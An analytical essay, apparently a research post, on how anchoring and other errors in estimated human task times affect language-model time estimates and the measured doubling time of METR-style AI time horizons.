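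They distinguish scope perception from anchoring mainly by where the estimates fall. They expect anchoring to cluster estimates around the number people saw, and scope perception to raise estimates without such clustering. This test is weaker than it sounds, because anchoring can shift estimates a lot without bringing them close to the anchor. People who considered whether the Mississippi is 70 miles long, for example, gave a median estimate of 300 miles. Strack and Mussweiler's explanation of anchoring is also close to scope perception, because in both, a long duration brings to mind the features of a long job.

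Goswami and Urminsky's later experiments give better evidence. Longer time limits still raised estimates when the limits were arbitrary and the person doing the work didn't know about them, so the judges can't simply have believed that people slow down to fill the time available. People's ratings of the size of the job statistically accounted for the link between limits and estimates. On its own, that result could mean that people settled on a high estimate first and then described the job as large. But the effect also weakened when the researchers weakened the association between long limits and big jobs, which is harder to explain unless limits change how big a job seems. Experienced managers showed the effect too, in a setting they knew well.

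If a long deadline makes a programmer think a job includes extra work, as a list of long time bands can, a precise description of what the job covers would correct her. If the deadline simply makes larger numbers seem more plausible, the description might make little difference.

### The same question put to language models

Çalıklı and Alhamed repeated Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's experiments with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models that are now several generations old. They first used the original description of the dinner website, and ran each form of the question 30 times per model. These are the median estimates in working hours, next to those of the software professionals:

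| | Ordinary question | How much fits into a week? |
|---|---|---|
| Software professionals | 220 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,200 | 150 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 160 | 80 |

Mentioning a week lowered every median, by a factor of 2 for Gemini and 17 for GPT-4. It also brought the models much closer to the professionals, mainly because GPT-4 and Llama gave such high answers to the ordinary question. (Thirty answers from one model are more like one person's answers on 30 occasions than the answers of 30 people. The very small p-values therefore show that each model was consistent, and say little about how other models would behave.)

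The main experiments covered more tasks. Çalıklı and Alhamed took 704 user stories from three open-source software projects and combined them in groups of eight, which made 88 descriptions, although 72 of these came from a single project. They gave each model the role of a project manager and chose the setting that makes its answers vary least. They also varied the period in the question from one week to two and four weeks, using the same 88 descriptions:

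| Median estimate in hours | No period | 30 hours | 60 hours | 120 hours | Logarithmic index, 30 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4,000 | 150 | 220 | 360 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,850 | 150 | 195 | 360 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 135 | 180 | 300 | 0.58 |

A period four times as long raised the estimates by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, although the work was the same. The estimates were for the effort needed after the first period. A longer period leaves less work for later, so any legitimate effect should have lowered them.

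Çalıklı and Alhamed calculated the index in hours and got values between 1.5 and 4, which they interpret as a highly significant anchoring effect. Some of their indices don't match their own medians, and recalculated values range from 1.5 to 2.75. As with the handwritten pages, these values are above 1 because the answers were far larger than the anchors. The logarithmic index of about 0.6 still indicates a strong anchoring effect, roughly twice the students' 0.32 in the handwriting study, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

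The answers to the question without a period can be used to check the weighted average, because they are not used to calculate the index. The medians for 30 and 120 hours are enough to calculate U, the estimate the model would have given with no anchor. U is about 2,370 hours for both GPT-4 and Llama, and 1,040 hours for Gemini. Their actual medians for the question without a period were 4,000, 2,850 and 1,000 hours respectively. The match is surprisingly good, given that U is up to 16 times as large as the answers used to calculate it. It may be partly luck, since there were only three models, and the two questions differed in more than the period.

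GPT-4 and Llama may instead have decided how many rounds of work the stories would need and multiplied by the length of a round, much as the revenue baseline was multiplied in Cotra's forecast. Most of their answers for the 30-hour period were exactly 150 hours, or five 30-hour weeks, and their median for the 120-hour period was 360 hours, or exactly three periods. The number of rounds fell from five to three as the rounds became four times as long, when it should have fallen to little more than one. Either way, the period had a large effect on the answer, but a warning to ignore irrelevant numbers might not help a model that uses the number in a calculation.

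Nobody measured how long the stories took to build, so we can't tell from the experiment which estimates were more accurate. But Çalıklı and Alhamed regard eight stories as a typical load for a sprint, a work period that usually lasts less than a month. Ten developers working 30 hours a week would put in 1,200 hours over four weeks, so GPT-4's estimate of 4,000 hours looks much too high, and the anchor probably improved its estimates.

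The period also removed most of the differences between the estimates. For the ordinary question, the middle half of GPT-4's estimates ran from 2,000 to 5,000 hours. With a 30-hour period, every estimate in the middle half was 150 hours, although the 88 descriptions were all different. The models also agreed more closely with one another, as their medians differed by a factor of 4 without a period and only 1.1 with one. Agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may just be responding to the same prompt.

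Changing the models' role in the prompt had a large effect even without an anchor. When Çalıklı and Alhamed told the models that they were developers who would do all the work themselves, GPT-4's median for the ordinary question fell from 4,000 to 800 hours, Llama's from 2,850 to 1,200, and Gemini's from 1,000 to 300. They conclude that the role mattered less than the period. This is true for questions that mentioned a period, where the role hardly changed the medians. For the ordinary question, changing GPT-4's role changed its median by a factor of 5, compared with 2.4 for quadrupling the period.

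Çalıklı and Alhamed measured only the answers, so their experiments can't show whether models and people anchor for the same reasons, even though the results are similar. A model could produce this pattern because long work periods appear alongside big projects in the text it learned from. That would be a version of scope perception, and perhaps people acquire the habit in much the same way.

### Estimating human task time from a description

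The periods in these questions weren't presented as evidence of how long the stories would take. In practice, someone using a model to estimate task times would more likely give it reference times for typical tasks, as Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) did in *BRIDGE*. They asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an experienced person would need for tasks from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Cybench contains challenges from security competitions, in which competitors break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

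The prompt for each task included its description and a list of time bands, with examples of the kind of work that belongs in each. These are the bands:

| SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|
| 5 to 15 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 45 minutes to 2 hours |
| Over 4 hours | 2 to 5 hours |
| – | 5 to 10 hours |
| – | Over 10 hours |

The models had to answer with a single number instead of choosing a band. For SWE-bench, the prompt also included an instruction to lean toward higher estimates when uncertain, because engineers tend to underestimate.

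Liu and colleagues' main interest was in a method that doesn't ask for estimates at all. It infers how long a task takes people from how often AI models succeed at it. The method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, the probability of success is

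$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A model succeeds half the time when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, b. The number a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, its probability of success is 98% when a is 3.92, the figure Liu and colleagues give for METR's tasks. The probability is 75% when a is 1.10, their figure for GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work.

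Difficulty has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues compared it with the human times for METR's 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 takes a person 30 minutes, the method would predict 68 minutes for a task of difficulty 1 and about two and a half hours for one of difficulty 2.

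This method did better than the model estimators on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, its median predictions rose steadily with the time categories that human annotators assigned to the tasks. The estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 covered too narrow a range and hardly separated the longer categories. On Cybench, 92.3% of the method's predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. The model estimators put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. As a result, far fewer of their estimates fell within that range.

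The SWE-bench comparison tests the models against annotators' estimates. The annotators chose among four categories (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours), and nobody timed a person on the problems. The prompt used the same category boundaries, which might be expected to help the models match the annotators, so their poor separation of the longer tasks is more striking.

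Cybench's recorded times are those of the first competitors to solve each challenge. The prompt asked about an experienced person working alone, who would normally take longer than the winner. If individual times typically vary by a factor of two and 20 people attempt a challenge independently, the fastest will on average need a little over a quarter of the typical time. Some of the apparent overestimates may therefore be correct for the person the prompt described. The other method's success is also a little puzzling, because it was calibrated on METR's times for ordinary successful attempts by skilled people and should predict longer times than the winners achieved.

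Anchoring on the middle of the listed bands could explain the narrow range of the SWE-bench estimates. For example, suppose a model would estimate 8 hours for one problem and 5 minutes for another without seeing any bands. If it then gives a weight of 0.3 to a typical time of 30 minutes, its answers become

$$480^{0.7} \times 30^{0.3} \approx 209 \text{ minutes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5^{0.7} \times 30^{0.3} \approx 9 \text{ minutes}$$

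The long problem moves from "over 4 hours" into the band below it. If every problem gets the same weight, the whole range shrinks by 30% on a log scale.

But careful estimates from limited information also have a narrow range. A short description of a software fault often says little about how hard the fault is to find. Write ρ for the correlation between the logarithm of the true time and the best estimate one could make of it from the description. If an estimator makes the best use of the description, the estimate for a task with true time T will on average be

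$$\ln \hat{T} = m + \rho^2 (\ln T - m)$$

where m is the average logarithm of the true times. If ρ is 0.5, a task that takes four times as long as usual gets an estimate only 4^0.25 ≈ 1.4 times as high as usual. The long tasks look badly underestimated, yet no one could do better on average with the same information. This is the same reason the best forecast of next year's hurricanes is close to the long-run average.

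The instruction to lean toward higher estimates could also have raised the estimates for short tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't try the prompts without the bands or with different bands, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

A simple test would be to give a model the same tasks twice, quadrupling every reference time in the second run. The estimates would rise by a factor of 2.3 with a pull of 0.6, as in Çalıklı and Alhamed's experiments, or by about 1.3 with a pull of 0.18, as for the invented programmers. Çalıklı and Alhamed's questions come close to such a test because they give different work periods, but a work period is not a reference time for similar tasks. Reference times could have a larger effect, because they look like evidence about the answer, or a smaller one, because a list doesn't draw attention to any single time.

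Inferring times from success rates avoids showing an estimator a number to anchor on. However, any error in METR's times, some of which are experts' estimates, will carry over into the predictions. The method also treats whatever is hard for AI models as slow for people, so a task with a faulty test that rejects correct solutions would look extremely long. Some SWE-bench predictions reach 64 hours, and some of those tasks may have faulty tests.

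Liu and colleagues left out Cybench challenges that no model had solved, because the method can't reliably determine how difficult they are. The longest and hardest tasks matter most for measuring the best systems, and someone still has to time people on those tasks or estimate how long they take.

### A model's own running time

Several researchers have asked models to estimate how long the models themselves will take on a task. These estimates are easier to check, because an experimenter can run the model and time it. They may seem more useful for judging human task time than they are, since the same job might take a programmer a day and a model ten minutes.

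Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing code and summarising text, which took them between 1 and 90 seconds. Before each task, the model estimated its own time in seconds. The abstract reports that models overestimated by a factor of 4 to 7, but this describes only two of the four:

| Model | Median estimate divided by actual time | Correlation with actual time |
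|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Garikaparthi ran the two smaller models on his own hardware. On average, they underestimated how long they took, and their estimates had no significant relation to the models' actual times. OLMo3-7B overestimated the time for trivial and easy tasks and underestimated it for hard ones, so its estimates covered too narrow a range, like those in *BRIDGE*.

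Language models struggle to estimate how long they will take on a task. Garikaparthi points out that they can learn how long people take from their training text, but a prompt doesn't include how fast the model is running. The same few lines of code might take a model 4 seconds to write on one machine and 20 on another. A model could therefore estimate a person's time to write a program well and still have no basis for estimating its own.

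Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, so he selected 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task with the higher difficulty label was faster. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11, and Garikaparthi concludes that it relies on apparent complexity instead of knowledge of its own speed.

That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. He chose these pairs because the obvious cue was wrong, and any estimator who relies on a generally useful cue will do badly on exceptions to it. The tasks in one pair took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, a difference too small for anyone to predict easily. A model that was guessing would have about a 3% chance of scoring 2 or lower, but if all four models tested were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 12%.

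Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer models on longer work. They used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including programming, office work and automated research. Each model worked as an agent, which means that it could use tools and take many steps without help. They asked the agent for a forecast in minutes, then gave it the task in a separate session with no time limit. They tested Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI:

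| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | Factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | Factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | Factor of 3.8 |

These agents overestimated how long their work would take, whereas people usually underestimate. On average, Sol's estimates were about 3 times the actual time, Astra's 1.4 times and Fable's 1.3 times. Each agent did each task only once without a time limit, so some of the error comes from normal variation between runs.

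The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the agent's running time, so their range wasn't too narrow. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithms of forecast and running time and found slopes of 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. A slope of 1 means that forecasts rise in proportion to running time, and a slope of 0 means that they don't change with it.

Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had done much worse in a preliminary study where every task was to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Both forecast about an hour and a half for most of the programs, and their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19, respectively. Opus 4.8 looked fairly accurate overall because it happened to take 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5 made similar forecasts but took 17.5 minutes on average.

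Newer models may be better at this, but the tasks probably matter too. It's easy to predict that a multiple-choice question will take less time than a research project, but much harder to predict which of two programs will take longer to rebuild. If the descriptions had a ρ of 0.5, even the best possible forecasts would have a slope of 0.25. SWE-bench also consists of one kind of task, so a model could do badly on it and still tell short tasks from long ones in a more varied collection.

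In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Sol only the task, then added its documentation, and then added tools for exploring it. Sol's time estimates grew with each addition but became no more accurate. Longer descriptions may make a job seem bigger to a model, as longer deadlines do to people, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

They also asked agents how long a finished task had taken. With the full record of its session, Sol's estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Removing timestamps and other clues about time from the record increased the error to a factor of 5.4. Sol had apparently been reading the time from the record, which was sensible. When a model gives a lot of weight to numbers in its prompt, its accuracy depends on how good those numbers are as evidence.

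In one of their preliminary experiments, they asked Fable 5 and Sol, over 4,100 sessions, how long a task would take a skilled human professional, an advanced AI agent or the model itself. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The models gave similar times for themselves and for people on short tasks, but on long tasks their estimates for people were roughly ten times as long. Both models expected people to be faster only at work that involves operating a computer's desktop.

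Small changes in wording had much less effect. Asking how long it would take to "finish" a task instead of "complete" it changed the estimates by about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. Those last two phrases describe much the same person. The role had a large effect in Çalıklı and Alhamed's experiments, but there it changed who does the job, because the models went from estimating a company's work as its manager to estimating their own work as a developer.

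The most extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code. Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or 4,000 hours, for a person. Sol's estimates were 240 and 250,000 minutes. The models' answers about people sometimes included the name of the person who first did the work. If the models started from the time the original took, this self-generated anchor may have been too high, because someone rebuilding a program already has a finished design to follow. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had no timed human attempts to compare with these estimates, so nobody knows whether 4,000 hours is too long.

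## How errors in task times change a measured growth trend

An anchor that distorts human task times also distorts every time horizon calculated from them. Its effect on the doubling time usually matters more than its effect on any single horizon, because forecasters use the doubling time to project years ahead. Some errors in task times leave the doubling time unchanged, while others make it too long or too short.

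### Fitting a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. An AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Using each task's human time, t, the researchers then fit a logistic curve for the system's probability of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

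This is the curve from *BRIDGE*, with task difficulty replaced by the logarithm of human time and system ability replaced by the logarithm of h, the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which gives the 80% time horizon:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

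If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours. In March 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

Every task affects both horizons, including tasks far shorter than either. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better than the real one, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. An error in the times of short tasks could therefore change the horizon of a very capable system.

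The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. For systems released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Growth has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon in this update doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The examples below use a true doubling time of 4 months.

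### From task times to the trend

The results in the next few paragraphs come from algebra on METR's formula, not from an experiment or a published analysis. Write $\hat{t}$ for the estimated time of a task that really takes t, and suppose that

$$\ln \hat{t} = c + k \ln t$$

The constant c makes all the times longer or shorter by the same factor. The number k stretches or squeezes their range on a log scale. Substituting this into the exponent of the logistic curve gives

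$$\beta(\ln h - \ln t) = \frac{\beta}{k}\left(\ln \hat{h} - \ln \hat{t}\right), \qquad \ln \hat{h} = c + k \ln h$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is an ordinary logistic curve for the estimated times, and it gives every task the same probability of success as before. It's therefore the best fit to the estimated times, with a horizon of $\hat{h}$ and a slope of β/k. This means the measured horizon has the same error as the time estimate for a task as long as the true horizon. The same is true of the 80% horizon.

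If the true horizon doubles every D months, its logarithm rises by (ln 2)/D a month. The logarithm of the measured horizon rises k times as fast, so the measured doubling time is D/k, regardless of the constant c.

### Times that are all wrong by the same factor

Suppose estimators imagine a slow worker, so all their estimates are twice the true task times. Then k is 1, a true horizon of 16 hours is measured as 32 hours, and the measured doubling time is still 4 months. The measured horizon reaches any given length one doubling too early, so forecast dates based on it are 4 months too early, however far ahead they are.

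Kwa and colleagues use OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to compare an error in the horizons with an error in the trend. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If all the horizons were really half as long, that date would be delayed by only 0.6 years. If the doubling time were really twice as long, it would be delayed by 4.8 years.

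### A pull toward one anchor

Now suppose the estimators would have been right without an anchor, but they all see the same reference value, A, and give it a weight of w:

$$\ln \hat{t} = (1-w)\ln t + w \ln A$$

This is the weighted average from earlier, with the true time in place of the unanchored estimate. It makes k equal to 1 − w, so the measured horizon and doubling time are

$$\hat{h} = h^{\,1-w}A^{\,w} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{D} = \frac{D}{1-w}$$

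With a pull of 0.3 and an anchor of 1 hour, a true horizon of 16 hours reads as 7.0 hours. The doubling time reads as 5.7 months instead of 4. The table follows a series that starts when the true horizon is 1 hour:

| Months | True horizon | Measured with a 1-hour anchor | Measured with a 4-hour anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2.6 hours | 4.0 hours |
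| 16 | 16 hours | 7.0 hours | 10.6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 18.4 hours | 27.9 hours |

A measured horizon is correct when the true horizon equals the anchor, too long when the true horizon is below it, and too short when the true horizon is above it. The error is easy to miss because researchers who checked their estimates on 1-hour tasks would find nothing wrong, yet by month 24 the measured horizon would be too short by a factor of 3.5.

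The points would still lie on a straight line on a log scale, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the error either. Someone who extrapolated the measured series from month 16 would expect the horizon to take another 26 months to reach 167 hours, but the true horizon would get there in about 13 or 14 months.

The pull also brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together, which makes the system look more consistent than it is. If β is 1, the true horizons at month 16 are 16 and 4 hours, but with the 1-hour anchor the measured values are 7.0 and 2.6 hours.

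With a pull of 0.6, roughly the index in Çalıklı and Alhamed's experiments, the measured doubling time would be 10 months. Both 0.3 and 0.6 are examples, not estimates of the error in any real series.

### An anchor that changes

Raising the anchor from 1 hour to 4 hours multiplies every measured horizon by 4^0.3, or about 1.5, although the AI systems haven't changed. If researchers re-estimate all the task times and recalculate the old horizons, the whole series moves up and the doubling time stays at 5.7 months. If they use the new estimates only for new systems, the 1.5-fold increase looks like about three and a half months of progress at the measured rate of growth.

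The anchor could also rise gradually, for instance if researchers keep replacing the examples in a model estimator's prompt with longer ones as AI systems improve. Let g be the true growth rate in doublings per year and $g_A$ the growth rate of the anchor. If researchers measure each system with the anchor in use at the time, then

$$\text{measured growth rate} = (1-w)\,g + w\,g_A$$

A true doubling time of 4 months is 3 doublings a year. With a pull of 0.3, a fixed anchor gives a measured rate of 2.1 doublings a year. If the anchor doubles once a year, the measured rate is 2.4 and the doubling time is 5 months. An anchor that doubles 3 times a year gives the correct doubling time, and one that grows faster makes progress look too fast. For example, an anchor that doubles 5 times a year gives a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

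A measured trend can depend heavily on the tasks used, even without anchoring. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although the systems themselves had not changed. The measured doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

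### Tasks sorted into bands

If researchers sort anchored estimates into time bands, the labels on the bands are wrong too. To find what a band really contains, raise each of its limits (in hours, with an anchor of 1 hour) to the power 1/(1 − w). With a pull of 0.3, that gives:

| Band on the label | True times of the tasks in it |
|---|---|
| 15 to 30 minutes | 8 to 22 minutes |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 22 to 60 minutes |
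| 1 to 2 hours | 1 to 2.7 hours |
| 2 to 4 hours | 2.7 to 7.2 hours |
| 4 to 8 hours | 7.2 to 19.5 hours |
| 8 to 16 hours | 19.5 to 52.5 hours |

If an AI system succeeds at half the tasks in the 2-to-4-hour band, an analyst using the geometric midpoint would put its horizon at 2.8 hours, but the midpoint of the true times is 4.4 hours. Each band also covers a wider range of true times than its label suggests, so a system whose true horizon doubles every 4 months takes 5.7 months to move up a band.

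The list of bands may itself be the anchor, since Schwarz and Hippler think people treat the middle of a list as typical. A list from 15 minutes to 8 hours has a geometric midpoint of 1.4 hours. As AI systems improve, researchers need longer tasks and might add bands up to 32 hours, moving the midpoint to 2.8 hours. With a pull of 0.3, this shift would raise the horizons by about 23%.

### Estimates that spread too widely

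Estimators can also exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks. Then k is above 1 and the measured doubling time is too short. If k is 1.25, a true doubling time of 4 months is measured as 3.2 months.

Kwa and colleagues may have found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' time bands. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for systems from the same period. They then paid contractors to attempt six of the problems. Four were from the under-15-minute band, which they had assigned a time of 3.9 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on these, a geometric mean of 33. The other two, from the 1-to-4-hour band, were assigned 120 minutes and took an average of 132.

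The assigned times for these two bands therefore differ by a factor of 31, and the contractors' times by a factor of only 4. This gives a k of ln 31 / ln 4, or about 2.5, which would change a doubling time of 143 days to 58. That is fairly close to 70 for an estimate based on six problems.

Part of the excess spread comes from the lowest band, which has no obvious lower limit. The 3.9 minutes is the geometric midpoint of 1 and 15. With a lower limit of 5 minutes, which Liu and colleagues used for the same band, the midpoint would be 8.7 minutes, k would be 1.9, and the doubling time would be 75 days. An arbitrary choice about the easiest problems can thus noticeably change the trend.

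It's also not clear that the annotators were wrong. They were asked to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, whereas the contractors were new to it. On METR's own software, maintainers fixed three issues in 5 minutes each, and contractors took 69 to 93 minutes on the same issues. A fourth issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution wasn't good enough to use. The contractors took about 1 to 1.5 hours longer on each issue.

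Adding roughly the same number of minutes to every task narrows the range of times on a log scale. The shorter doubling time could then be right for an engineer who knows the code and the longer one for a newcomer. If learning the code takes about an hour for any task, the difference between the two doubling times should mostly disappear once horizons reach several days.

### Random error and uneven pulls

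The algebra assumes a constant pull, a single anchor and no random error. The last assumption is false. METR compared its researchers' advance estimates with the times of people who later completed the same tasks, and concluded that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Timing people is only modestly more accurate, with about 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three.

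When time estimates contain random error, the tasks with the highest estimates are disproportionately overestimated ones, so a system that completes them looks more capable than it is. METR expects this to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and to lower 80% horizons in general.

To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more random error to the task times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.6, equal to about two and a half months of growth at a doubling time of 4 months. The correction was small for systems released before Opus 4.5. Random error may therefore have made recent growth look faster, while a pull toward a fixed anchor would make it look slower, and the two could partly cancel. METR is very unsure of the size of the effect, because adding as much error as the data already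 contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

Random error also changes how to interpret estimates that cover too narrow a range, like those of the model estimators in *BRIDGE*. Calculating k from the narrow range and using it to correct the doubling time can be a mistake. A careful estimator who knows little about each task will keep her estimates close to the average. Of the tasks she estimates at 16 hours, about half will take longer and half will take less. A system with a true horizon of 16 hours will succeed at about half of them, so its measured 50% horizon will be right, but its 80% horizon will be too short.

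The anchored estimators in the earlier example also gave a narrow range of estimates, but the tasks they estimated at 7 hours all took 16. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to group tasks by their estimates and time people on each group. If tasks estimated at 16 hours typically take 16 hours, the narrow range isn't distorting the 50% horizon. Grouping tasks by their true times instead would make the careful estimator look heavily anchored.

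The pull is unlikely to be constant either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an expert set the time for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's collection because METR had no valid timed result. Suppose researchers could time people on every task up to 4 hours and had to estimate the rest, with a pull of 0.3 toward 4 hours. The measured doubling time would be 4 months until the horizon reached 4 hours, then rise to almost 6 months. AI progress would appear to slow just as the tasks became too long to time.

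Using different anchors for different tasks could distort the trend less. If each estimator sees a figure from a similar job, the anchors rise with the true times. For example, if every anchor were half the true time, a pull of 0.3 would lower every estimate by 19% without changing the doubling time. Anchors unrelated to the tasks would add random error as well as pulling estimates toward the anchors' average.

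### Equal ratios are not equal steps

Even perfect task times wouldn't make every doubling of the horizon an equal improvement in AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems, replacing the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, f, that can rise at different rates:

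$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the ability of an AI system, while β and f are the same for all systems. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI, though the paper's preferred version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The estimated curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of 10. If ability rose at a steady rate, the horizon would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then more slowly.

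Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the curve was just fitting noise by repeatedly leaving out groups of related tasks and predicting the systems' results on them. Their models did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same success curves for the strongest systems, so the finding matters more for the earlier part of the trend than for its latest points.

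Nguyen and Fithian treat the human times as accurate, so errors in those times could have produced some of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in recorded time between such tasks may therefore have little to do with how hard the work is.

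Nguyen and Fithian also found that the ability scores, α, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own revised horizons do. METR's series may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task a system can complete. If so, anchoring would affect the series somewhat less than the algebra suggests, at least as a ranking of systems. The simplest models that produce ability scores use only which tasks each system completes, so a wrong human time can't affect the scores. But converting a score into hours still requires human times, and any anchoring in those times would affect the result.

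Measured horizons have still grown exponentially, but METR's collection had no tasks longer than about 30 hours when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it, and the curve could take any shape beyond that. If it were flat between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement in AI could multiply the horizon by ten. If it were unusually steep there, the horizon would grow more slowly even if AI systems kept improving at the same rate.

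## AI progress measures that rest on estimated task times

Whether these errors affect a published trend depends on where its human times come from. METR has timed people on most of its tasks. Other researchers asked annotators or language models for estimates, either because they couldn't afford to time people or because they were studying real work that nobody had done without AI. No one appears to have tested any of these series by giving the estimators different reference values, so the evidence on anchoring is indirect. It comes mostly from how the researchers asked for the times and how their results compare with other measures.

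### METR's time horizons

METR's series relies on timed work more than the others do, but much less for long tasks than for short ones. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on 5 of these 31, one fewer than in the smaller collection, and used estimates for the other 26, or about 84%. The share of shorter tasks with estimated times is about 20%, based on Nguyen and Fithian's figure of 29% for the whole collection.

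With the new collection, the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days with the old one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old horizons for the earliest models instead of rerunning them.

Anyone who estimates a 20-hour task after working with a collection like this has seen many shorter measured times, which could act as anchors. If these anchors lowered the estimates for long tasks, the newest systems would have longer horizons, and recent growth would be faster, than METR reports. METR's comparison of its advance estimates with later attempts can't rule this out, because it requires completed attempts and METR has few timed results for long tasks.

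METR also treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treated the times as uncertain and recalculated the results in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about five months of progress at a doubling time of 4 months.

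These results are reassuring about random error and about errors that affect every task alike, but less so about anchoring, which changes the ratio between long and short times. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could have the same effect, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. Suppose the recorded times for 15-minute tasks are right, but METR gave the 8-hour tasks to people who worked twice as fast as usual and finished in 4 hours. The ratio between the long and short recorded times would then be 16 instead of 32. A pull of 0.2 would reduce the ratio by the same amount, and in either case a true doubling time of 4 months would look like 5.

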